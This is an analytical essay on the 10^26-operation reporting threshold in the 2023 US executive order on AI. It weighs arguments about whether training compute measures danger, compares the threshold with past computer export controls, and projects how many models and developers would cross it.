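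The order's opponents disagreed about whether it helped the leading AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities* (2023) called it an early Christmas present for OpenAI's Sam Altman. Bindu Reddy, who thought the order ridiculous and hard to enforce, said it was, if anything, not good for OpenAI. She thought search engines would gain most, because they could keep doing things that the order discouraged AI models from doing. Agustin Lebron argued that the threshold would encourage OpenAI's competitors, since a company that stayed below it could compete on more equal terms.

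Anti-monopoly campaigners did not treat the order as favouring large companies either. On 5 December 2023 the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and about ten allied groups wrote to Lael Brainard, director of the White House's National Economic Council. They commended the order but asked for further measures to stop Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon from dominating AI. They wanted the government to invest in public infrastructure, support open-source software and consider breaking up the largest firms' businesses. They shared the critics' fear of concentration but thought the government had done too little.

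### Regulating applications instead of models

Ng, Fan and Doshi wanted the government to regulate the uses of AI rather than the development of models. Fan gave health care and self-driving cars as examples of products that should meet stringent requirements and perhaps pass audits. Under this approach, a company that put a language model into a medical device would have to show that the device was safe, but the company or volunteers who had trained the model would not have to file reports.

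Fan argued that compute was the wrong thing to measure. He described a lethal machine made from a small image-recognition system, a classifier trained to guess ethnicity, and a gun mounted on a robot dog, and said the software would need fewer than 100 million parameters. Nobody would have had to report it, because the order's definition started at tens of billions of parameters and the training compute would have been far below the threshold. Fan concluded that the order could burden open-source software while missing such machines.

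Fan's example shows that a small model can be used to kill people, but not that a very large one is safe. He also did not suggest that rules on applications would have stopped the man with the robot dog, since murder is already illegal. Rules about products work best on organisations such as hospitals and car makers, which are easy to find and could lose their reputation or licence.

Mowshowitz applied this objection particularly to open-weight models. He argued that if a developer publishes a capable model, people will modify it and use it for anything it can do, and telling them not to will have little effect. To enforce rules on uses, the government would have to watch what people asked of every general model, which would be far more intrusive than asking a few companies about their largest training runs. He also noted that most of the order did concern applications, with separate sections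 on privacy, discrimination, health and education.

Samuel Hammond, an economist who supported the threshold, gave another reason for looking at models directly. New abilities are hard to predict before a general system exists, so officials cannot write a rule for each use in advance. He called the threshold the light-touch approach because it confined special oversight to a few laboratories. Brian Chau, who was suspicious of the administration, also thought compute-based limits were "basically fine", but he worried about what else officials would do with a register of models and datacentres.

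Supporters of the application approach could reply that the law already treats most general-purpose tools this way. Sinofsky pointed out that a doctor who makes a bad diagnosis cannot escape liability by blaming the computer, and he thought existing rules covered every use of AI. The two sides disagree about how much harm someone might do before the law can respond. Punishing fraud or negligence afterwards is tolerable because society survives each case. Mowshowitz feared that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe that might leave nobody to enforce the law, and he supported the threshold because it allowed scrutiny of the model before that could happen. Ng, whom the syndicated article in the Press Herald also quotes, struggled to see how humanity could go extinct, and regretted not having argued more strongly against such fears.

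Andreessen Horowitz kept this position after the order was revoked. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, still argue for regulating harmful use rather than model development. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode with Casado, the firm's representatives add that governments should wait until they better understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning those it adds to existing risks. They consider rules on development hard to define and easy to evade.

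### Supporters of openness who welcomed the order

Some careful advocates of open models thought the order was good news. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford reviewed its provisions within a day or so of its publication. Their analysis, *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, sorted the policies that might affect openness into six groups: licensing and liability, registration and reporting, defence of likely targets, transparency, competition, and support for research. They found something in the order from every group except licensing and liability, the policies they most wanted to avoid.

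Liability would make developers answer for what users did with a model, which developers can't control once they have published the weights. Narayanan and colleagues thought that strict enough liability would amount to a ban on release. They also doubted that licensing would work for long, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling and governments would need more and more surveillance to find everyone training one.

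They did not regard reporting as a "deal breaker". Every open model so far was well below the threshold, and as they read the order, nobody would have to register a fine-tuned version of an open model. They doubted that compute could predict how dangerous any one model was, but thought the reports might give the government a better picture of the overall risks. They saw that officials might later use the register as a step towards licensing, and expected some developers to train models just under the threshold if reporting proved burdensome.

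They preferred to defend against misuse by protecting what an attacker might target. They did not believe governments could keep capable AI away from bad actors, so they liked the order's plans to find weaknesses in critical software and improve the screening of synthetic DNA buyers. These measures would help whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no model at all. Mowshowitz agreed that the measures were worth taking, but could not see how they would be enough if anyone could obtain the most capable models without restrictions.

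Narayanan and colleagues' complaints were nearly the reverse of Horowitz's. They wanted more disclosure from developers, and found a "glaring absence" of requirements to publish information about training data, the workers who label it, or how people use the models. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* quotes them on this point and adds that the order avoided taking a position on open-source development. Narayanan and colleagues also wanted more public money. They welcomed the order's pilot of a shared national computing resource for researchers, but would have preferred a well-funded international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to build open models as good as the leading commercial ones.

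Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* takes a similar position, on behalf of scientists, engineers, activists and entrepreneurs. Its signatories wanted to lower the barriers for new developers and protect independent research. They also wanted to help regulators adopt tools to monitor large-scale AI systems, an aim Doshi and Sinofsky would have opposed.

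## Whether training compute measures danger

Clément Delangue compared the threshold with lines of code, according to Tech Newsday's *President Biden takes action on AI regulation* (2023). He is partly right. Line counts are a bad way to judge software, because a long program may do a great deal or may just be carelessly written, and a better programmer can often get the same result with far less code. Training compute similarly measures the work that went into a model, not what the model can do. The comparison is less fair about cost, since anyone can pad a program with useless lines for free, while a company that spends $100 million on chip time expects a better model in return.

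Critics who called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary meant different things, and a reply to one objection does not answer the others. Some meant that nobody had produced evidence for choosing this number over, say, 10^25 or 10^27. Some meant that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Others accepted that bigger models can do more, but denied that this made them more dangerous.

### Where the number came from

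The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Officials wanted to exempt existing systems, and 10^26 was the next power of ten above the leaked figure for GPT-4, but 5 × 10^25 would also have exempted them. A day after the signing, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* likewise described the rule as one for models significantly more powerful than GPT-4. According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 news article, people who had written such rules acknowledged that the rules were an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best systems of the day from a more powerful next generation.

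*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published in the same month as the order, proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who train very large models. It suggested starting at the compute used for GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, so that the scheme would cover those models and anything larger. The order set its threshold above the compute used for GPT-4.

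Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expressed the difference in dollars in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore have immediately covered far more companies.

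Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the fullest case against the threshold. Hooker, who headed a research lab at the AI company Cohere, writes that no policy with a compute threshold has justified its choice, and that it is hard even to trace how the idea spread so quickly. She wanted governments to first ask a range of experts for technical reports, and to say which risks they expected to appear at which scale. Ben Horowitz was blunter, asking on a podcast quoted by KSL what would happen if curing cancer took a model of size 10^26. The order would have allowed a developer to train such a model as long as it sent in a report.

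The Institute for Law & AI argues in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the lack of a published reason does not by itself make a threshold a bad one. Most characteristics are continuous, so nothing changes suddenly when something crosses a "talismanic number", but governments set thresholds anyway. A driver at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 69, yet a speed limit of 70 is more useful than an instruction to drive sensibly, because drivers and police both know what is allowed.

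Hooker thinks fixed limits work when the thing they measure is well understood and barely changes from year to year, and she has no objection to speed limits or blood-alcohol limits for drivers. Doctors can keep one cut-off for low birth weight because babies will weigh much the same in ten years. She thinks the relation between compute and ability changes far too quickly for a fixed limit to work.

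The separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences is harder to defend. The order gives no reason for that number either. Heim and Koessler support the general threshold but are unsure about this one, because researchers have published little on whether more compute makes biological models more capable. For specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, they think data quality matters much more than compute. They also say such tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a compute rule could cover many developers.

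According to Hooker, by July 2024 the protein model xTrimoPGLM had been trained with about six times the order's biological limit of 10^23 operations, and many other models were within a factor of ten of that limit. She saw no sign that these models were much riskier than their predecessors.

### How well compute predicts ability

Heim and Koessler's case for compute has three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The first step has the best evidence, because researchers have fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that relate compute to loss across many models. Heim and Koessler concede that every step is imperfect and that the errors add up.

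Hooker questions whether compute predicts ability. She argues that developers can get more from the same compute by improving their data, for instance by removing duplicates. If a smaller dataset works as well, training takes fewer operations. Developers can also improve a model after pretraining by teaching it to follow instructions, connecting it to a search engine, or letting it read longer documents, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Most of these methods add little or nothing to the count of operations.

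A new architecture, or arrangement of a model's parameters, can change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Hooker doubts that any forecast based on the architectures of 2011 would have held true in 2012, when convolutional neural networks transformed image recognition. The transformer did the same for language models after 2017. She expects another such change because today's networks learn inefficiently. They are trained on every example equally often, and much of the extra capacity in a very large model is used to learn rare patterns that make up a small part of the data.

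Hooker's examples come mostly from open-weight models. Meta's Llama-3 8B, Google's Gemma 27B and Cohere's Command R 35B all outperformed the far larger Falcon 180B. Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Cohere was Hooker's employer, which may have influenced her selection.

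These comparisons use parameter counts, but the order's threshold was set in operations. A small model trained on a great deal of text uses more compute than its size suggests. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers trained their largest model on 3.5 trillion. By the 6-times rule, that makes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama-3 8B therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. It still scored higher with less compute, so Hooker's point holds, but the gap is smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Heim and Koessler also warn that developers can easily inflate the results of standard tests, so leaderboard scores need some care.

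Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws predict loss, and do so well only under fairly stable conditions. Performance on actual tasks is often much less regular. Skill at writing code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have jumped or stalled. Many published scaling curves are based on fewer than a hundred models, because each data point requires training another one. Officials set the threshold where they expected unfamiliar abilities to emerge, a choice Hooker thinks the science could not yet support.

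Her argument can also support a reporting requirement, because if nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, officials have more reason to hear about the largest models early. Heim and Koessler give this as the advantage of setting the threshold above the best existing models, because models that exceed it may have abilities that no one has seen before. They add that a regulator who chooses 10^26 should already have concluded that no current model is worrying, even after fine-tuning and other improvements.

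David Vorick, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order*, called compute a "highly valid proxy for capability" but said this could change. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes beat bigger ones, but notes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Hooker's examples do not contradict this, because none of her small models was the best in the world. A new small model can beat an old large one while the best models of each year are still the largest.

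Hooker's last group of objections concerns how compute is counted. Several leading systems are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's weights. Hooker would count the compute used to train every expert, but no policy had specified this. Companies often combine several models in one product, which may be riskier than any of the models alone. A model that serves many languages needs more compute to do equally well in each, so a single threshold disadvantages developers who try to reach more people. Hooker also sees an advantage in counting operations, since the total does not depend on the brand of chip. She warns, as do Narayanan and colleagues, that some developers would find ways to stay under the threshold.

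### From ability to harm

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a guide for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, treats how ability relates to risk as a separate question. Risk also depends on what data a model learned from, where people use it and how much safety training it has had. Hooker gives the example of two models trained with equal compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, though the model with safety training presents far less risk.

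Her example works better for closed models than for open ones. If two developers publish the weights of equally capable models, a determined attacker can soon fine-tune them to behave alike. For decisions about releasing weights, a rough measure of underlying ability may therefore be more informative than good behaviour at release.

Katie Link of Hugging Face considers the laboratory work, which remains slow, expensive and unpredictable, the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Instructions are already online. A model could therefore become much better at biology without making an attack much easier. Heim and Koessler also say that risk depends on how many people want to do harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Neither a count of training operations nor a test of the model measures these factors.

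Small models can do harm as well, as Jim Fan's armed robot dog was meant to show. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) observes that some of the largest models at the time were capable enough for harmful uses, yet all of them fell below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. This is correct, but the order did not treat every model below the threshold as safe. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would apply copyright and privacy rules to every general-purpose model, and discrimination rules wherever an employer or school uses AI.

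The most important gap for open weights, noticed by Narayanan and colleagues, is that fine-tuning can change a published model's behaviour with too little compute to trigger a report. For Llama 2 70B, 1% of the training compute is 8.4 × 10^21 operations, about one twelve-thousandth of the threshold. Someone who used that much compute to adapt the model for fraud would not have had to report it to the government, and Meta would not have had to report the original model.

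The reporting gap is smaller for an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the original developer would have had to report its test results. Heim and Koessler think testers should fine-tune a model before they judge it, to show what others could turn it into, and should repeat the tests periodically on improved versions. Officials would then learn what people might do with the published weights, but not who was doing it. A compute threshold could identify those people only if it were low enough to cover almost everyone who works with AI.

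### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute a crude proxy, but they disagree with her about what a threshold is for and say her paper lacks nuance on this point. Under their scheme, officials would use compute to select which models to examine, and the developer's obligations would depend on the results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly describes the threshold as a trigger for reports and tests.

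Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller ecological assessment only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society. This threshold is easy to check and leaves out thousands of small websites, although crossing it does not make a platform harmful.

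A cruder measure should trigger a lighter duty. Heim and Koessler thought the order mostly followed this principle, because it asked companies for information and left mitigation to them. When the duty is only to report, large but mediocre models are a minor problem. If Falcon 180B had taken 10^26 operations to train, its developer would have sent in a report and officials would have learned that the model was unremarkable.

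A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error than a harmless one above it, because nobody examines the dangerous model and finds the mistake. Heim and Koessler admit that a high threshold may miss risky models, but they defend compute as a measure by comparing it with the alternatives. Tests of a model's abilities are more closely related to risk, but they come later, they can seldom prove that an ability is absent, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. A company might also choose the tests it expects to pass. Direct estimates of risk depend heavily on expert judgement, because nobody has much experience of AI disasters.

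Other work on thresholds also supports a limited role for compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as an even less direct measure of risk than a model's abilities, and advises against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says compute is most useful as an initial measure, because better data or a new architecture can improve a model's abilities without more compute.

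Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would rank new models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5–10%. The index could include compute, general performance and specialised tests for risks that concern the government, such as help with biological weapons. Regulators could rank biological models separately from general ones. One precedent she cites is the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. She also wants an agreed method for counting operations.

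A fixed percentage would give regulators a predictable workload, whereas the number of models above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations is projected to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 by the end of 2028. But her proposal could have been much harder on open-source developers than the order was. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the order's threshold, according to Heim and Koessler. Under her proposal, if developers released 2,000 models in a year, regulators would need information on all of them to identify the top 5–10%, or 100 to 200 models. An index based on test results would also come too late to give notice of a planned training run. And a fixed percentage would subject the same share of models to scrutiny whether many of them were dangerous or none were.

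### Models that think for longer

The defenders' best evidence was that the leading models had also used the most training compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 was probably an exception. OpenAI had not published the figures, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was the better model. According to Epoch AI, this was because OpenAI had concentrated on improving a smaller model after pretraining. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger training runs for GPT-6.

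One reversal between two very large models from the same company is only a weak objection to using compute as a filter. A threshold well below both would have caught both, though a threshold between them would have caught only the weaker one. The reversal is a stronger objection to Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pretraining compute, which they gave partly because fine-tuning usually added so little. If a developer moves a large share of its computation into later training, their method gives a lower figure for a better model.

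Developers and users can also use more compute when a model answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the main reasons thresholds based on training are losing their value. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In best-of-n sampling, it produces several answers and the software picks the best. Both can improve the results without changing the model's weights.

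Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses about two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Its training compute stays the same, and someone who has downloaded the weights can use this extra compute without telling the developer or the government.

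The extra work has to be repeated for every question, however, so large-scale use still requires a lot of chips. The order also required reports of large computing clusters, which would have shown the government who had those chips. Heim and Koessler also doubted that improvements after pretraining could let a model skip several generations, since some of these improvements work better on models that are already strong. GPT-5 does not refute this, because its developer did not start from a weak model. But judging a model in 2026 by its training compute alone left out a growing part of what made it useful or dangerous.

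### What 10^26 bought three years later

The better-known problem with a fixed threshold is that as researchers improve their algorithms, they need less compute to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means that efficiency grew nearly threefold each year, and the range implies yearly growth of between about 1.8 and 5.3 times.

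At three times a year, the gain between October 2023 and October 2026 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. A developer could then match a 2023 model of 10^26 operations with

10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute in late 2026 that buys what 10^26 bought in late 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 times | about 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
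| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3 times | about 150 times | 7 × 10^23 |

At the fastest rate, a developer would need less compute than Meta used for the largest Llama 2. Even at the slowest rate, the model would be far below the reporting threshold. All three rows extend a trend in how well models predict text, which Epoch AI measured only up to 2023. Nobody has measured a comparable trend for help with weapons or hacking, where progress might have been faster or slower.

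In 2023 this was an argument for a stricter rule as well as against the existing one. Mowshowitz expected 10^26 operations to produce more and more intelligence, and thought the government might have to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, a measure that adjusts the count for better methods. At the middle rate of improvement, a model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2026 would have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^27 in 2023 terms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute, because researchers disagree about which performance test to base it on and outsiders would need access to company secrets to check the figure.

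Heim and Koessler also give reasons for lowering the threshold more slowly than efficiency improves. Society may learn to cope with models of a given ability, for example by using AI to repair software before attackers can exploit it. Lowering the threshold would also bring in developers with less money, which they acknowledge leaves regulators with a dilemma.

Whether the threshold should have risen or fallen depends on its purpose. To keep covering models of the same ability, Commerce would have had to cut it from 10^26 to about 3.7 × 10^24 by late 2026. Officials had intended in 2023 to keep it just above the largest existing models, which would have meant raising it. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have had to reach 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, about 1,700 times the lower figure.

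The threshold was arbitrary in the sense that no fixed amount of compute corresponds to a fixed level of ability for long, and the drafters never said whether they wanted to track ability or the size of the leading models. But compute could still help officials decide where to look, contrary to the broader criticism. In 2023, the few companies that could afford 10^26 operations were also the ones most likely to build something new and dangerous, and requesting a report was an easy way to find out whether they had.

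## Whether a fixed number would come to cover small developers

Reaching the reporting threshold cost more than $100 million in 2023, which kept small developers out of the rule, but computing gets cheaper every year. Andrew Ng made this point in his remark about today's supercomputer and tomorrow's pocket watch. In a post of 31 October, the day after Biden signed the order, Ng (2023) argued that more and more developers would reach a fixed threshold, including small companies without the compliance staff of big technology firms. Paul Graham of Y Combinator worried about individuals as well as companies. He did not claim to know how to regulate AI, but he thought this approach was heading towards "regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate". Suhail Doshi expected an iPhone to match Microsoft's cloud one day, and thought the rule would then seem comical.

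Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that a threshold left at 10^26 would eventually apply to more developers. He also accepted Graham's description, since he wanted the government to be able to control computing power if AI became dangerous enough. He did not think the wider coverage would be much of a burden, because a company with an obviously safe model would only have to report the number of operations, the datacentre and the standard tests it had run.

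The pocket watch comparison is about speed, but the model threshold counted total operations. At 40% of its dense 16-bit speed, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If their speed rose at that rate, a single chip could perform that many operations in a year by about 2041. Graham's fear fits the separate rule on computing clusters better, because that rule measured speed and covered individuals. But at the same rate, one chip would not reach the cluster threshold until about 2046.

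### The PlayStation 2 and the Power Mac

Yann LeCun cited the precedent of export controls on fast computers, which came to cover Sony's PlayStation 2 games console in 2000. Something like this did happen, but under Japanese controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, Japanese law required a licence to export more than $472 worth of goods with military uses. The console cost $376, so a traveller could take one abroad but needed permission for two. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of $18,900.

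Hong (2000) writes on the website Game Developer that Japan's Trade Ministry first acted in March because of the console's encryption, then added restrictions in April because its parts could be adapted for weapons. Newspapers compared the console's image processing with that of missile guidance systems. None of these accounts mentions a fixed limit on operations per second. Widescreen Review reported that the ministry was moving to simplify the procedure by 18 April, and that Sony officials told reporters it meant little more than extra paperwork.

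Apple's Power Mac G4, which exceeded a US export limit on computing speed in 1999, would have been a better example for LeCun. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* says the rules kept even the slowest model out of about 50 countries. Apple advertised this, boasting that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time. President Clinton had already raised the limit, according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, but the new limit did not take effect until January 2000.

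McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain the delay in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. The limits were measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Congress had required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia, and had made the president wait six months after justifying any increase in the limit. Exporters needed a licence under this provision only if an agency objected within ten days, so "ban" may be too strong a word for the restrictions on civilian sales to those countries.

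The main licensing limit rose much faster than the PlayStation story suggests:

| When the government set or announced it | Level above which exports needed a licence (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 on are for civilian buyers in China, Russia and other countries that the United States considered a proliferation risk. After the PlayStation episode, the government raised this limit three times in less than two years. It rose almost a thousandfold from 1992 to 2002, about doubling each year. In December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that computers up to 190,000 MTOPS could go to most destinations without a licence.

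Without these increases, the critics' prediction would have come true. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. The Arms Control Association reported in 1999 that hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses were about to buy machines that exceeded the old limits. It also reported that the administration had delayed that year's increase to deflect partisan attacks. Clinton came to support ending the controls, but the statute required him to keep them.

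Although the increases kept the controls off ordinary buyers, another weakness was that the government had not worked out what the remaining controls were for. In the Federal Register (2000), it justified the 28,000 limit on the grounds that computers of that speed were widely available, which made the limit realistic to enforce. GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, reviewed the president's justification. McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise its criticism that the administration had raised the limits to match what people could buy, without saying clearly which military uses it wanted to prevent at each level. Buyers could also link several permitted machines into a more powerful one.

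The AI threshold would have been easier to change, because Commerce did not have to wait six months or justify an increase to Congress, but nothing obliged Commerce to raise it.

### The models above 10^26

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first developer known to have passed the threshold. It unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025, after training it on about 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in the group's data with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations. It came 23 months after the release of GPT-4, as Scharre's ten-month doubling time implied.

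It also came a month after Trump revoked the order. While the rule was in force, xAI would have had to report the run in progress, but no model known to exceed the threshold came out before the revocation. These are the available estimates for some of the largest models, including open-weight ones:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | closed |
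| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | closed at release |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | closed |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | closed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | open |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | open since August 2025 |

The estimates come from Epoch AI, which has to infer many of them because developers seldom publish enough detail. It considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible for Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic may not have crossed the threshold with that model. OpenAI may have crossed it with GPT-4.5. Three months on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would come to about 3 × 10^26 operations, almost five times the figure in the table. Epoch AI gives no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

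In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, although Epoch put the long-term growth in the largest runs at about fivefold a year. Secrecy may partly explain why no larger run was known. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another reason, that the leading companies were spending much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods. Testers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

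### Open-weight models

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model in the table, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was 38% of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with a model of that size. In mid-2025 Meta was still training a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold.

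More recent open-weight models have often used less compute, because many of them are mixtures of experts. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion for each token. Z.ai says it trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a fifteenth of the threshold. Someone who put all 744 billion parameters into the formula would get 1.3 × 10^26 and conclude that Z.ai had crossed it. That would be a mistake, since the chips never perform those extra operations.

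Grok 3 could well be the first open-weight model above the threshold. When xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, Musk promised to publish those of Grok 3 in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan in February 2026. Publication would end the open-source movement's exemption in practice, but xAI is one of the richest developers in the industry, and a reporting rule would have applied to it whether or not it shared the weights.

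### More models and more companies

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds. They expected the total compute for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

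They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median number of models above 10^26 was 7 by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026, 47 by the end of 2027 and 81 by the end of 2028. In nine out of ten runs, the 2028 figure was between 45 and 148. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges. This is a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

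The forecast may be too high. Its range for the end of 2025 was 3 to 11 models over the threshold, and the table above has three, one of them doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the growth Kumar and Manning assumed for total AI compute. But their database leaves out less prominent models, and developers may have crossed the threshold without publishing the figures. In May 2025, Epoch AI published a separate forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

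Both forecasts count models, not companies. If four companies each released five models above 10^26, the total would be 20, but the rule would cover only four developers, all of which would know how to file a report. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, the number of models above 10^26 reaches 61 by 2030, even though only one or two developers keep up the spending needed for the very largest runs.

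More companies would cross the threshold as the largest runs grew further beyond it. In Epoch AI's median scenario, those runs grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 3, the largest run of early 2030 would be about 8,000 times the threshold. A 10^26 training run would then be modest by the leading companies' standards, and many of the 200 models could come from firms that are not giants. The record up to July 2026 suggests slower growth, but even much slower growth would eventually take the largest runs far past 10^26.

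### When the price would reach $10 million and $1 million

How soon small companies could cross the threshold depends partly on how fast computing gets cheaper. In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, while spending on hardware for the largest run grows about threefold. Cheaper computing and longer training runs together account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 a year. Because longer runs do not make each operation cheaper, 1.5 is probably a somewhat high estimate of how fast hardware costs fall.

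The following dates start from the earlier estimates of $126 million and $280 million for a run of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and assume that the price falls steadily:

| Yearly gain in operations per dollar | Year a $126 million run costs $10 million | ... and $1 million | Year a $280 million run costs $10 million | ... and $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 2033 | 2042 | 2036 | 2045 |
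| 1.5 times | 2030 | 2035 | 2032 | 2037 |
| 1.65 times | 2028 | 2033 | 2030 | 2035 |

The last row applies the estimate for chip efficiency to price, which probably overstates the gain per dollar because better chips usually cost more. Developers could also save money by training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit. At the middle rate, that would make each date a little under two years earlier. A shortage of chips would make the dates later.

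So Ng was right that a fixed threshold would come to cover small developers, but this would have taken longer than his pocket watch comparison suggests. The companies Jack Clark had in mind, which could spend more than $10 million on a training run, would have reached the threshold around 2030, and a startup with $1 million in the mid-2030s. The startup would then have faced the 10% reporting cost in the earlier example, unless reports proved as easy to write as Mowshowitz expected.

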